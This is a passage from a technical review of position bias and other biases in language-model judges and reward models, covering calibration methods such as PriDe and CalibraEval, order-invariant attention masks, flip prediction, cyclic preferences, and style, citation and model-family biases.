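| 1 | 0.70 | +0.15 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.25 | −0.30 |

With a separate draw, the best response gets no reinforcement and the third-best does. In a large group with the same spread of quality, the order would contribute a variance of 0.0225 and quality 0.0125, so 64% of the variation in rewards would come from the order. Because the method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the extra variation would shrink the part of the signal that reflects quality by about 40%.

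The trainer can avoid this without extra calls by choosing the position at random once for each prompt and using it for the whole group. Positions then stay balanced across prompts, and the order effect cancels within each group.

The cancellation is exact only if the order adds the same amount to every reward, which isn't always possible because a win rate can't rise above 100%. In the logistic model with an order effect of 2, a response as good as the reference wins 88% of the time when it comes first. If the judge gives one verdict on each of eight such responses, all eight win in about 36% of groups, compared with less than 1% for an unbiased judge. A group with equal rewards gives the model no training signal, so a strong bias wastes many groups even when all responses share a position.

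In *Writing-Zero*, the trained judge compares each response with another from the same group, and the verdict, +1 or −1, serves directly as the training signal. Without subtraction, a shared order effect would remain in every reward, adding noise without favouring any response over another. The method also discards groups in which one verdict is too common, so a strong preference for either position could remove many useful prompts.

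Judging each response in both orders also addresses position bias, but it takes more compute. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) average, over the two orders, the judge's probability that a response beats a reference answer. Xu and colleagues use the same average and point out that a response identical to the reference scores exactly 50%. Rubric-ARM uses verdicts instead of probabilities, so a response earns 1 for winning in both orders, 1/2 for winning in one and 0 for losing in both.

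When the judge sees each pair in both orders, a constant bonus for one position cancels before the trainer compares the rewards. The rewards are also meaningful outside the group, which they aren't when all responses share a position. This matters if the trainer wants to know whether the model now beats the reference, as well as which of its responses is best.

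## Can a judge be corrected or built so that order cannot matter?

Developers can build a judge whose verdict cannot depend on answer order by changing which parts of the prompt the model reads together. In a November 2026 experiment, this did not reduce average accuracy, although the model chose among short options and did not judge long answers. Two simpler remedies are less complete. Calibration corrects a finished judge for its average position preference but leaves many verdicts unstable. Scoring each answer separately eliminates the effect of answer order, but the order of the scoring rubric can still affect the scores.

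### Dividing out the preference for a place

PriDe, a method that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues developed for multiple-choice questions, assumes that a model's probabilities are the product of two independent parts:

observed probability ∝ preference for the place × belief about the content

The "preference for the place" includes any preference for the letter that goes with it, and the method removes both together.

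The evaluator can estimate the preference and correct for it without knowing the right answers. To estimate it, the evaluator takes a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and has the model answer each one in several orders, so that every option appears once in every place. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each place. Because every option contributes equally to each mean, the effect of content cancels and only the preference remains. The model answers all other questions once, and the evaluator divides its probabilities by the average preference and rescales them.

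Suppose a judge gives the first answer a probability of 80% when X comes first and 60% when Y comes first. The geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69 for first place and √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28 for second, or 71% and 29% after rescaling. On a new pair, the judge gives the first answer 65%. Dividing each answer's probability by the rescaled mean for its position gives 0.65/0.71 = 0.92 for the first answer and 0.35/0.29 = 1.21 for the second. After rescaling, the first answer has 43%, so the second answer wins.

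With two answers, this is the same as estimating the order effect b on a sample and subtracting it from the log-odds. The first answer then needs more than 71% to win, instead of more than 50%. If the judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes first on a difficult pair, its verdict still flips when the order is swapped.

In tests on 20 models, PriDe reduced bias more than averaging over several orders did with the same small amount of computation. Preferences estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The method needs probabilities, which GPT-3.5 Turbo did not return, so the researchers approximated them by sampling 100 answers.

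### A curve instead of a constant

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, argue that a simple product is too crude a description of how preference and content combine. Their method learns a curve g that converts the judge's raw probability for "A" into a corrected one. It uses unlabelled pairs in three layouts:

| Layout | Raw probability of "A" | What an unbiased judge would return |
|---|---|---|
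| A: X, then B: Y | s₀ | s₀ |
| B: Y, then A: X | s₁ | s₀, because A still names X |
| A: Y, then B: X | s₂ | 1 − s₀, because A now names Y |

The method looks for the curve that makes the following sum as small as possible over all the pairs:

[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − ½[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

The first two terms penalise inconsistency between layouts. The third rewards separation between X and Y, because a curve that turned every probability into 50% would be perfectly consistent but useless. The curve must also never fall as the raw probability rises.

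The table shows how well each of six judges agreed with itself across layouts, averaged over three benchmarks. The measure is Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Uncorrected | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 31.1 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 23.6 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, 14B | 28.7 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, 72B | 77.5 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
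| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

CalibraEval did better than PriDe with every judge, but the gains were modest, and GPT-4o's results hardly changed. Telling the judges to avoid position bias lowered the average agreement of five of the six.

On RewardBench, CalibraEval removed most of ChatGPT's average preference but left its judgments very inconsistent. It cut the imbalance between ChatGPT's accuracy on "A" and on "B" by two thirds and raised overall accuracy from 65.3% to 67.1%, but kappa rose only from 20 to 32. A likely reason is that, with two answers, a rising curve can only move the cut-off, as PriDe does. It makes the same adjustment whether the order matters a great deal for a pair or not at all.

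### Scoring one answer at a time

Another reason to score answers separately, unrelated to their order, is that separate scores appear harder to manipulate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave lower-quality answers superficial features that judges tend to like. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of judgments based on separate scores.

Separate scoring has an order problem of its own, because a rubric that describes the scores from 1 to 5 is itself a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested this on six open models. Each judge scored every text ten times, with the list of scores in a different order each time, arranged so that every score appeared twice in every place. A judge without position bias would then choose each place 20% of the time. These are the results for summaries of news articles:

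| Judge | Chose the score listed first | Chose the score listed last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

This bias is less harmful than the one in pairwise comparisons, because the judge uses the same list for every answer and no answer benefits from its own position. It can still change which answer wins if it distorts some scores more than others. On prompts with four candidate answers, averaging over the ten orders instead of repeating the usual order changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and data set.

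That range probably overstates the effect of position bias. A judge that reads the same list ten times at temperature zero gives each candidate nearly the same whole-number score each time, so candidates will often tie. Averaging scores over different orders gives fractions that separate them. GPT-OSS-120B, which barely favours any position, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

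The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several scores. Moving a criterion within the list shifted its average score by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Most changes to the prompt did little to reduce the bias among score options. An instruction to ignore the order had almost no effect, and step-by-step checking reduced the bias by 8%. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it by about a third.

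The reward models in *One Bias After Another* also score one response at a time, and their position bias involved the order of options listed inside the text. The paper warns that a reward model could pass this bias on to the model it trains.

### Hiding the rival answer

A more thorough remedy changes the attention mask and the position numbers inside the model. Each answer's tokens may read the question and the earlier part of the same answer, but not the rival answer. Both answers also start from the same position number, directly after the question. The token that gives the verdict can read everything. Suppose the question takes up positions 1 to 100, X has 50 tokens and Y has 80:

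| Part of the prompt | Usual numbering, X first | Usual numbering, Y first | Changed numbering, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 101–150 | 181–230 | 101–150 |
| Y | 151–230 | 101–180 | 101–180 |
| Verdict | 231 | 231 | 181 |

With the changed mask and numbering, everything the model computes about X is the same whether X comes first or second, and the verdict token attends to the same two sets of results. The model is therefore order-invariant. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) proves this for a closely related design, in which tokens within an answer can also attend to later tokens in that answer.

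Shared numbering is not enough on its own. If the texts "Paris is great" and "London is awful" start at the same position number, "great" and "awful" also share a number. In a model whose tokens can all read each other, nothing then shows which city each word describes. The mask fixes this by preventing the tokens in one text from reading those in the other.

Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, measured what each change contributes. He trained versions of Gemma 3 1B to choose among short options and counted how often reordering the options changed the choice:

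| Version | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 8.3% |
| Options can't read each other | 3.8% |
| Options share a starting position | 12.2% |
| Both changes | 0.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from separating the options. When the options shared a starting position but were not separated, the model became more sensitive to order and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 79.6%. With both changes, the flip rate fell from 18.2% to 1.2% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 7.2% to 0.7% for Qwen3 4B. Accuracy on the main test rose by 3.1 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 1.2 for Qwen3 4B and 0.3 for Gemma. Amit trained each version only once, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance.

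Amit's design scores each option separately from its own tokens, all in a single pass, and combines the scores only when the model turns them into probabilities. Amit notes that ordinary attention can do better when the right choice depends on comparing the options directly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept that comparison by letting each answer attend to the other. Their method, PINE, processes each answer as if it came last and places the others before it by how strongly it attends to their content, with the most relevant nearest. None of these steps depends on the original order, and the model needs no retraining.

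PINE raised judges' accuracy by 8 to 10 points when they compared pairs of full answers to reasoning problems. An older method that blocks attention between texts did badly on tasks where the model had to write. An early version of PINE added up the attention to each answer instead of averaging it over the answer's length, which turned the position bias into a length bias.

### Eight methods on one model

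*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compares these remedies on the same typed decision model. They trained a baseline from Qwen3-1.7B on 891,107 examples in which the correct option appeared equally often in each position. They tested it on seven data sets: three of exam questions, three in which the model picks the purpose of a customer's or user's message from a set of 60 to 151 labels, and one in which it picks the next element to use on a web page.

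The model answered each question with K options in K different orders, so that every option appeared once in every position. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across all orders. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions the model got right in every order. With only two options, the gap between the two accuracies would be half the flip rate.

The table shows averages over the seven data sets. It leaves out one of the eight methods, which was too expensive to run on all of them.

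| Method | Average accuracy | Gap to worst case, in points | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 |
| PriDe | 67.9% | 12.5 | 1, plus the 5% sample |
| A fitted temperature for each place | 68.0% | 10.4 | 1 |
| Two rounds of training, reshuffled | 68.6% | 9.8 | 1 |
| Four rounds of training, reshuffled | 67.7% | 9.5 | 1 |
| Four rounds in a fixed order (control) | 67.1% | 14.2 | 1 |
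| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 | 2 |
| Average over 4 random orders | 68.5% | 5.0 | 4 |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 |
| Shortlist, then average | 68.5% | 0 | about 5 to 98 |
| Options read without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1 per option, plus 1 |
| Changed mask, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 1 |
| Changed mask in training | 67.9% | 0 | 1 |

The model trained with the changed mask matched the baseline's average accuracy and had no gap between orders. Adding the mask to the baseline after training lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Rounding errors still changed the answer in up to 0.06% of comparisons between two orders, but more precise arithmetic eliminated these changes.

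Reshuffling the training data seemed to help so little because most of its benefit went to offsetting the harm from repetition. In the control, four rounds of training in a fixed order widened the gap from 10.4 to 14.2 points, while four rounds with a new order each time narrowed it to 9.5, a difference of 4.7 points. This fits the argument that a model can memorise the position of the correct option when it sees the same example repeatedly. The extra rounds also lowered accuracy on the three data sets unlike the training material, from 59.5% to 57.1% with reshuffling and to 56.9% without.

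Averaging is much less effective with many options than with two. A pair has only two orders, so the judge can be run on both, but ten options have 3,628,800 orders. The method missing from the table rotates one list, as in ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. This puts each of K options in every place in only K passes, but B still comes directly before C in three of the four orders above. On the hardest exam questions, with up to ten options, rotations left a gap of 8.7 points, compared with 7.8 for eight random orders. Liu and colleagues suggest that rotations left a larger gap because they keep neighbouring options together.

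The shortlist method avoids this limit. It scores each option on its own, keeps the most promising ones, and averages over rotations of that shortlist. The scores determine both the shortlist and where the rotations start, so the original order has no influence.

An order-invariant judge can still be unfair. If an evaluator sorted the answers alphabetically before every judgment, their original order would not affect the verdict, but a judge that favours the first position would favour answers early in the alphabet. The shortlist method reduces this problem by putting each remaining option in every position, and the changed mask avoids it by giving all options the same position.

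A model that read the options without the question was also unaffected by their order, but its accuracy was 7.4 points lower. The loss was greatest on negated questions, where it was right 44.4% of the time and the baseline 68.0%. When asked which item is not an electromagnetic wave, it chose X-rays instead of sound, presumably because X-rays fit the topic. A judge that scores answers separately ordinarily reads the question with each one, so this result isn't evidence against that method.

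### Why one correction for all questions failed

PriDe and the fitted temperatures apply the same correction for each position to every question, and neither narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues infer that the baseline's sensitivity to order is mostly specific to the question, so the model may favour an early option on one question and a late option on another. A shared correction can't remove both preferences.

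The increase to 12.5 points overstates PriDe's failure. Most of it came from the three data sets with the longest lists, where PriDe had to estimate the model's preference for each of 60 to 151 places from a sample of 10 or 15 questions. On the other four data sets, the gap changed by less than a point. The fitted temperatures are better evidence, because the researchers fitted them on half of each data set, using the correct answers and all the tested orders, and still saw no improvement.

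The inference may not apply to every judge. The baseline's balanced training had probably removed most of its general preference for any place, leaving little for calibration to correct. Perplexity Decider also leaves little to correct, because its flips favour neither place on average. A shared correction could help Tev1 more, because it clearly favours the response in second place.

### More options and longer tasks

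The gap between average and worst case widens as the list of labels grows. On one set of 200 messages, the baseline's gap was 0.8 points with 4 labels, 4.8 with 20 and 11.0 with 60. Averaging over eight random orders reduced the gap, but it still grew from 0.1 points with 4 labels to 2.8 with 60.

Existing products have the same problem. Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, including OpenAI's Decisions API, whose worst-case accuracy was 98% of its average accuracy with 4 labels but only 44% with 151. Part of this drop comes from the measure, which requires the model to be right in 151 orders when there are 151 labels but in only 4 orders when there are 4. Two orders of the 151-label list gave different answers just 13.5% of the time.

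The errors also accumulate over a series of decisions. Mammoth, a 27-billion-parameter model, was the most robust of the ten in the earlier tests. On web tasks with at least five steps, its worst-case success was 88.8% of its average success after one step and 53.8% after five. This is close to the 55% expected if the steps were independent (0.888⁵). The order of options can therefore change the path of an agent that makes many small choices, even if each choice is fairly stable.

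### From short options to long answers

Liu and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that a small model can choose among short options without any sensitivity to order. It is weaker evidence about judges because none of the seven tests required the model to judge a written response, although the training data included 34,057 ratings of them. The controlled comparison used one base model and one training recipe, though a version with 4 billion parameters was also order-invariant and reached 74.3% accuracy.

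The method may slow a model more when texts are long. With the changed mask, the model took about 9% longer than the baseline to answer a short exam question, but 45% longer to answer one about a long document. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so evaluators can't use it with a closed judge. Models with unusual kinds of attention would need their own version of the method.

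Labels cause another problem for judges that write their verdicts. If the first answer is always called "A", the label reveals its position, so the order can affect the verdict again. Egressy and Stühmer had to remove the numbers from the options in one of their data sets for this reason. A text judge with the changed mask would need another way to name the winner.

Masking the two answers from each other may also reduce accuracy more when the answers are long. In the earlier test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, judges that were already trained lost 3 to 4 points of accuracy when attention between the answers was blocked, compared with 1.1 points for Liu and colleagues' baseline. Training with the mask might recover this loss, as it did for short options, but none of these studies trained a judge of long answers that way. For a single pair, averaging the probabilities from both orders already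 gives an order-invariant result, so the mask could save at most the second call to the judge.

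## What bias remains once the order is balanced?

Balancing the order stops either answer from gaining by its position on average, but it doesn't make the verdicts correct. A judge can still miss real differences between answers, give unreliable verdicts on individual pairs, and favour answers for their style or source. Biases about style and source are the hardest to deal with, because they favour the same answer in both orders and swapping the answers doesn't reveal them.

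### Preferences that flips hide

When a verdict flips with the order of the answers, counterbalancing usually records a tie, so any preference the judge had for the content of that pair is lost from the result. This affected Awuni and colleagues' study of whether judges favour their own model family. The judges and the answers came from the same four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), but no judge evaluated its own answers. Each comparison consisted of two judgments, one in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The two answers shared one point per comparison, and each received half a point if the verdict flipped.

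Comparing different judges on the same answers helps separate favouritism from quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 points on average and the other three judges gave them 0.544, a difference of 0.076. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families would have given a difference of 0.160, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Averaged over the four families, the judges' preference for their own family's answers was 0.067, or about 7 points in 100.

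More than half of the pairs flipped, and these contributed nothing to the 0.067. On the pairs that kept their winner, the preference was 0.211, about three times as large. This figure overstates the true preference with position bias removed, because whether a pair keeps its winner depends partly on the preference being measured. Leaving out the flipped pairs also exaggerates a better model's lead.

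An invented case shows how much this selection matters. Suppose two answers are equally good, so that other judges pick each of them half the time, but a judge from the same family as the first picks it 60% of the time. The true preference is 10 points. If the order has no effect and the two verdicts are independent, the favoured answer wins twice on 36% of pairs and loses twice on 16%. Among these consistent pairs it wins 69% of the time, so the preference looks like 19 points. The second row of the table adds an order effect of 2 in log-odds:

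| | Preference over all pairs | Preference over consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 10 points | 19 points |
| Order effect of 2 | 4 points | 19 points |

The figure for all pairs shrinks as the order effect grows, while the figure for consistent pairs is too high in both rows. In this example the true value lies between the two, but Awuni and colleagues warn that 0.211 isn't a formal upper limit for their data. Keeping only consistent pairs also changes how much each judge counts, since the Qwen judge picked the same winner in both orders on 58% of pairs and the Gemma judge on only 21%. A statistical model that includes the order effect would recover the lost signal better.

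### Predicting which verdicts will flip

A balanced average can be accurate even when many of the verdicts behind it are unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. When the judges picked the same winner after the responses were swapped, their first verdict agreed with the reference on 60% to 69% of pairs. When they picked a different winner, the first verdict agreed on 47% to 51%, about the 50% expected when two verdicts conflict.

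Shaik and colleagues tried to predict from a single order which pairs would flip. They recorded the judge's internal activity just before its verdict and trained a logistic regression (a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs) to tell flipping pairs from stable ones. On new pairs, the classifier rated a random flipping pair as more likely to flip than a random stable one 62% of the time for Llama and between 64% and 85% of the time for the Qwen models, compared with 50% for guessing. For every judge, this was better than a prediction from the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the verdict itself. The classifiers also worked on MT-Bench without further training.

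Random variation in the output did not cause these flips. When the researchers resent 100 of the prompts with the answers in the same order, no verdict changed, whereas swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

With such a classifier, an evaluator could save calls by judging a second time only the pairs it rates as likely to flip. Shaik and colleagues didn't test this, so the following estimates are rough and assume that the scores of flipping and stable pairs follow bell curves of equal width. For Qwen3-8B on MT-Bench, where 17% of pairs flipped, judging about 35% of pairs twice would catch 80% of the flips and use about 1.35 calls per pair instead of 2. For Llama on JudgeBench, catching 80% of the flips would require judging about 72% of pairs twice, which is hardly better than choosing them at random.

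The classifier can't detect whether a stable verdict is correct, and 31% to 40% of the stable verdicts were wrong. It also doesn't resolve the conflicts it finds. It can't be used with a closed model because it requires access to the judge's internal activity.

For closed models, an evaluator can use the judge's stated confidence instead, but how well this works depends on the judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared judges on 1,850 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. None of GPT-6 Astra's 23 flips had a stated confidence of 90% or more in the first order, but 40 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77 flips and 131 of Qwen3.5 27B's 187 did. Rechecking only the verdicts below 90% would therefore miss more than half of the flips for both Gemini and Qwen.

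### When preferences go round in a circle

A judge's preferences are cyclic if it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Cycles are a problem for leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent, because the ranking may depend on which opponent the evaluator chose.

Random placement can produce cycles by itself. If three answers are equally good and the order decides every comparison, randomizing the order amounts to three coin tosses. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a cycle would appear in a quarter of such questions.

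*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles in the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judges compared models in four groups of three, using the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models against a fixed opponent. The study compared random placement of the responses with averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders. The table averages the results over the four groups. Its last column also counts contradictions that involve a near-tie, for example when X ties with Y and Y with Z, but X beats Z.

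| Judge | Order | Strict cycles | With near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | random | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | both | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | random | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | both | 1.3% | 21.9% |

Using both orders removed about four fifths of GPT-4 Turbo's strict cycles and more than nine tenths of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Position seems to explain most of these cycles, although the balanced results average four calls per pair, which also removes some chance variation. Under random placement, GPT-3.5 Turbo's strict cycle rate was 19.4%, not far from the 25% that coin tosses would give.

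Xu and colleagues attribute less to position. They count near-ties, and on that count, judging each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%, depending on the group. They conclude that position bias contributes significantly but is "not the sole cause". Their direct evidence for another cause is weak, since 178 of the 180 contradictions that remained with GPT-4 Turbo involved at least one pair whose preferred answer changed with the order. This doesn't prove that position caused those 178, because both flips and contradictions are most likely when the answers are close.

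There is better evidence that cycles have another cause. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to reason step by step about the three most closely matched models, position bias fell, with all three comparisons stable on 301 instructions, up from 217. Yet strict cycles roughly doubled, from 23 to 47.

One possible cause of cyclic preferences is that a judge applies different standards at different times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles can arise from pooling several orderings, each consistent by itself. Suppose a judge ranks three answers X, Y, Z for accuracy, Y, Z, X for clarity and Z, X, Y for brevity, and applies each standard a third of the time. It then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each two-thirds of the time, even though the order in which the answers are shown has no effect.

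The effect on rankings is milder than a cycle. With both orders averaged, Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the overall win rates of 20 models, but only 20% of the models kept the same rank when each model in turn served as the fixed opponent. GPT-4o had a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 3 70B (68% to 67%) but a lower one against Claude 3 Opus (68% to 72%). The choice of instructions could partly explain gaps this small.

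Comparing every model with every other keeps the ranking from depending on any single opponent. With answer length controlled for, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, a small gain in a test of only 20 models. It also required 190 match-ups instead of 19.

### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question of how many days February had in 1900. (The example is invented.)

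> X: 28. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.
>
> Y: 29. The calendar adds a day every four years to keep the months in step with the seasons. Since 1900 is divisible by 4, it was a leap year, and February had its extra day.

X is correct. Suppose that, in log-odds, X gains 1 for accuracy, Y gains 2 for its fuller explanation, and whichever response comes first gains 0.5. The judge will then usually pick Y in either order, 62% of the time when Y comes second and 82% when it comes first. Averaging the log-odds across the two orders exactly cancels the advantage of first place and leaves Y ahead by 1.

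This is why a low flip rate is not a measure of accuracy. Li and colleagues' results on the 350 JudgeBench pairs, where one answer is objectively correct, separate the two:

| Judge | Winner changes | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 92.9% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9% | 82.6% | 4.5% |
| Jev | 11.1% | 74.0% | 14.9% |
| PairRM | 13.1% | 47.7% | 39.2% |
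| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.3% | 52.3% | 19.4% |

PairRM, a small model trained to compare answers, has almost the same flip rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro but is wrong in both orders on nearly nine times as many pairs. It also flips less than half as often as GPT-4.1 mini but is wrong in both orders twice as often. GPT-6 Astra has almost no position bias, so nearly all of its errors occur in both orders.

Some of those errors may be mistakes in the labels. On a benchmark of factual answers, a human reviewer checked 26 items that both Jev and GPT-6 Astra had supposedly got wrong, and found that the evidence didn't support the label on 24.

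A developer who trains only on pairs that get the same verdict in both orders would still keep all of the judge's consistent errors, including any that come from favoring elaborate writing.

### Style, citations and length

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of style with the order balanced. They used 500 prompts from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. Jev was right on 85.4% of pairs when both answers had the same style, and on 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Skywork, a reward model, did worst when the wrong answer was more elaborate, at 70.6%. It scores each answer separately and so cannot have position bias, which shows that a judge without position bias can still be swayed by style.

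Citations can have a similar effect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) took 200 answers to HotpotQA questions and added source labels and other signs of evidence without changing the content, so the right verdict on each pair was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Text added only to match the length had less effect than source labels, so length doesn't explain this.

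Instructions to ignore citations removed the preference, but the judges then often failed to choose the more complete answer. In 100 further pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out or weakened a step in the supporting argument. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. When the prompt told the judges to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and their other verdicts were ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time. That prompt was a stress test that required ties, so the milder one is a better guide to ordinary use.

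These ties hid a difference that people could see, and a total count of ties doesn't distinguish them from correct ones.

Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by splitting the task in two. A model first turned each answer into a standard record of its conclusion and supporting steps, without citations, and the judge then compared the records. The three judges chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time. The method costs five to six times as much as a single call. The model that writes the records also does some of the judging, because it notes which support is missing.

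Not every judge favors longer answers. When the two answers in a JudgeBench pair differed noticeably in length, Jev picked the longer one 46% of the time, and the longer one was better 50% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to test each judge for length bias instead of assuming it.

### Loyalty to a model family

Awuni and colleagues still found a family preference of 0.067 after balancing the order. It hardly changed when they controlled for answer length and estimated quality, or when they also controlled for human annotators' verdicts on a smaller set of pairs. The two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled, so subtler differences in quality could still explain some of the preference.

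Familiarity may explain much of a judge's bias toward answers from its own model family. On average, a judge assigned each token of an answer from its own family about twice the probability it assigned to tokens from other families. When the researchers included these probabilities in their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. This is a correlation, and text that a judge can easily predict might also be better in ways the other measures missed.

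A preference of this size could change a leaderboard. In one snapshot of the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0, neighbouring models were typically about 1 point apart, and only one of the nine gaps was larger than 6.7 points. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ.

The choice of judges can also change individual results. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a panel of all four families on 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of this difference is favouritism, because the judges also differ in ability and in how often their verdicts flip. An evaluator who wants to limit family preference still has to consider the candidates' families when choosing the panel.
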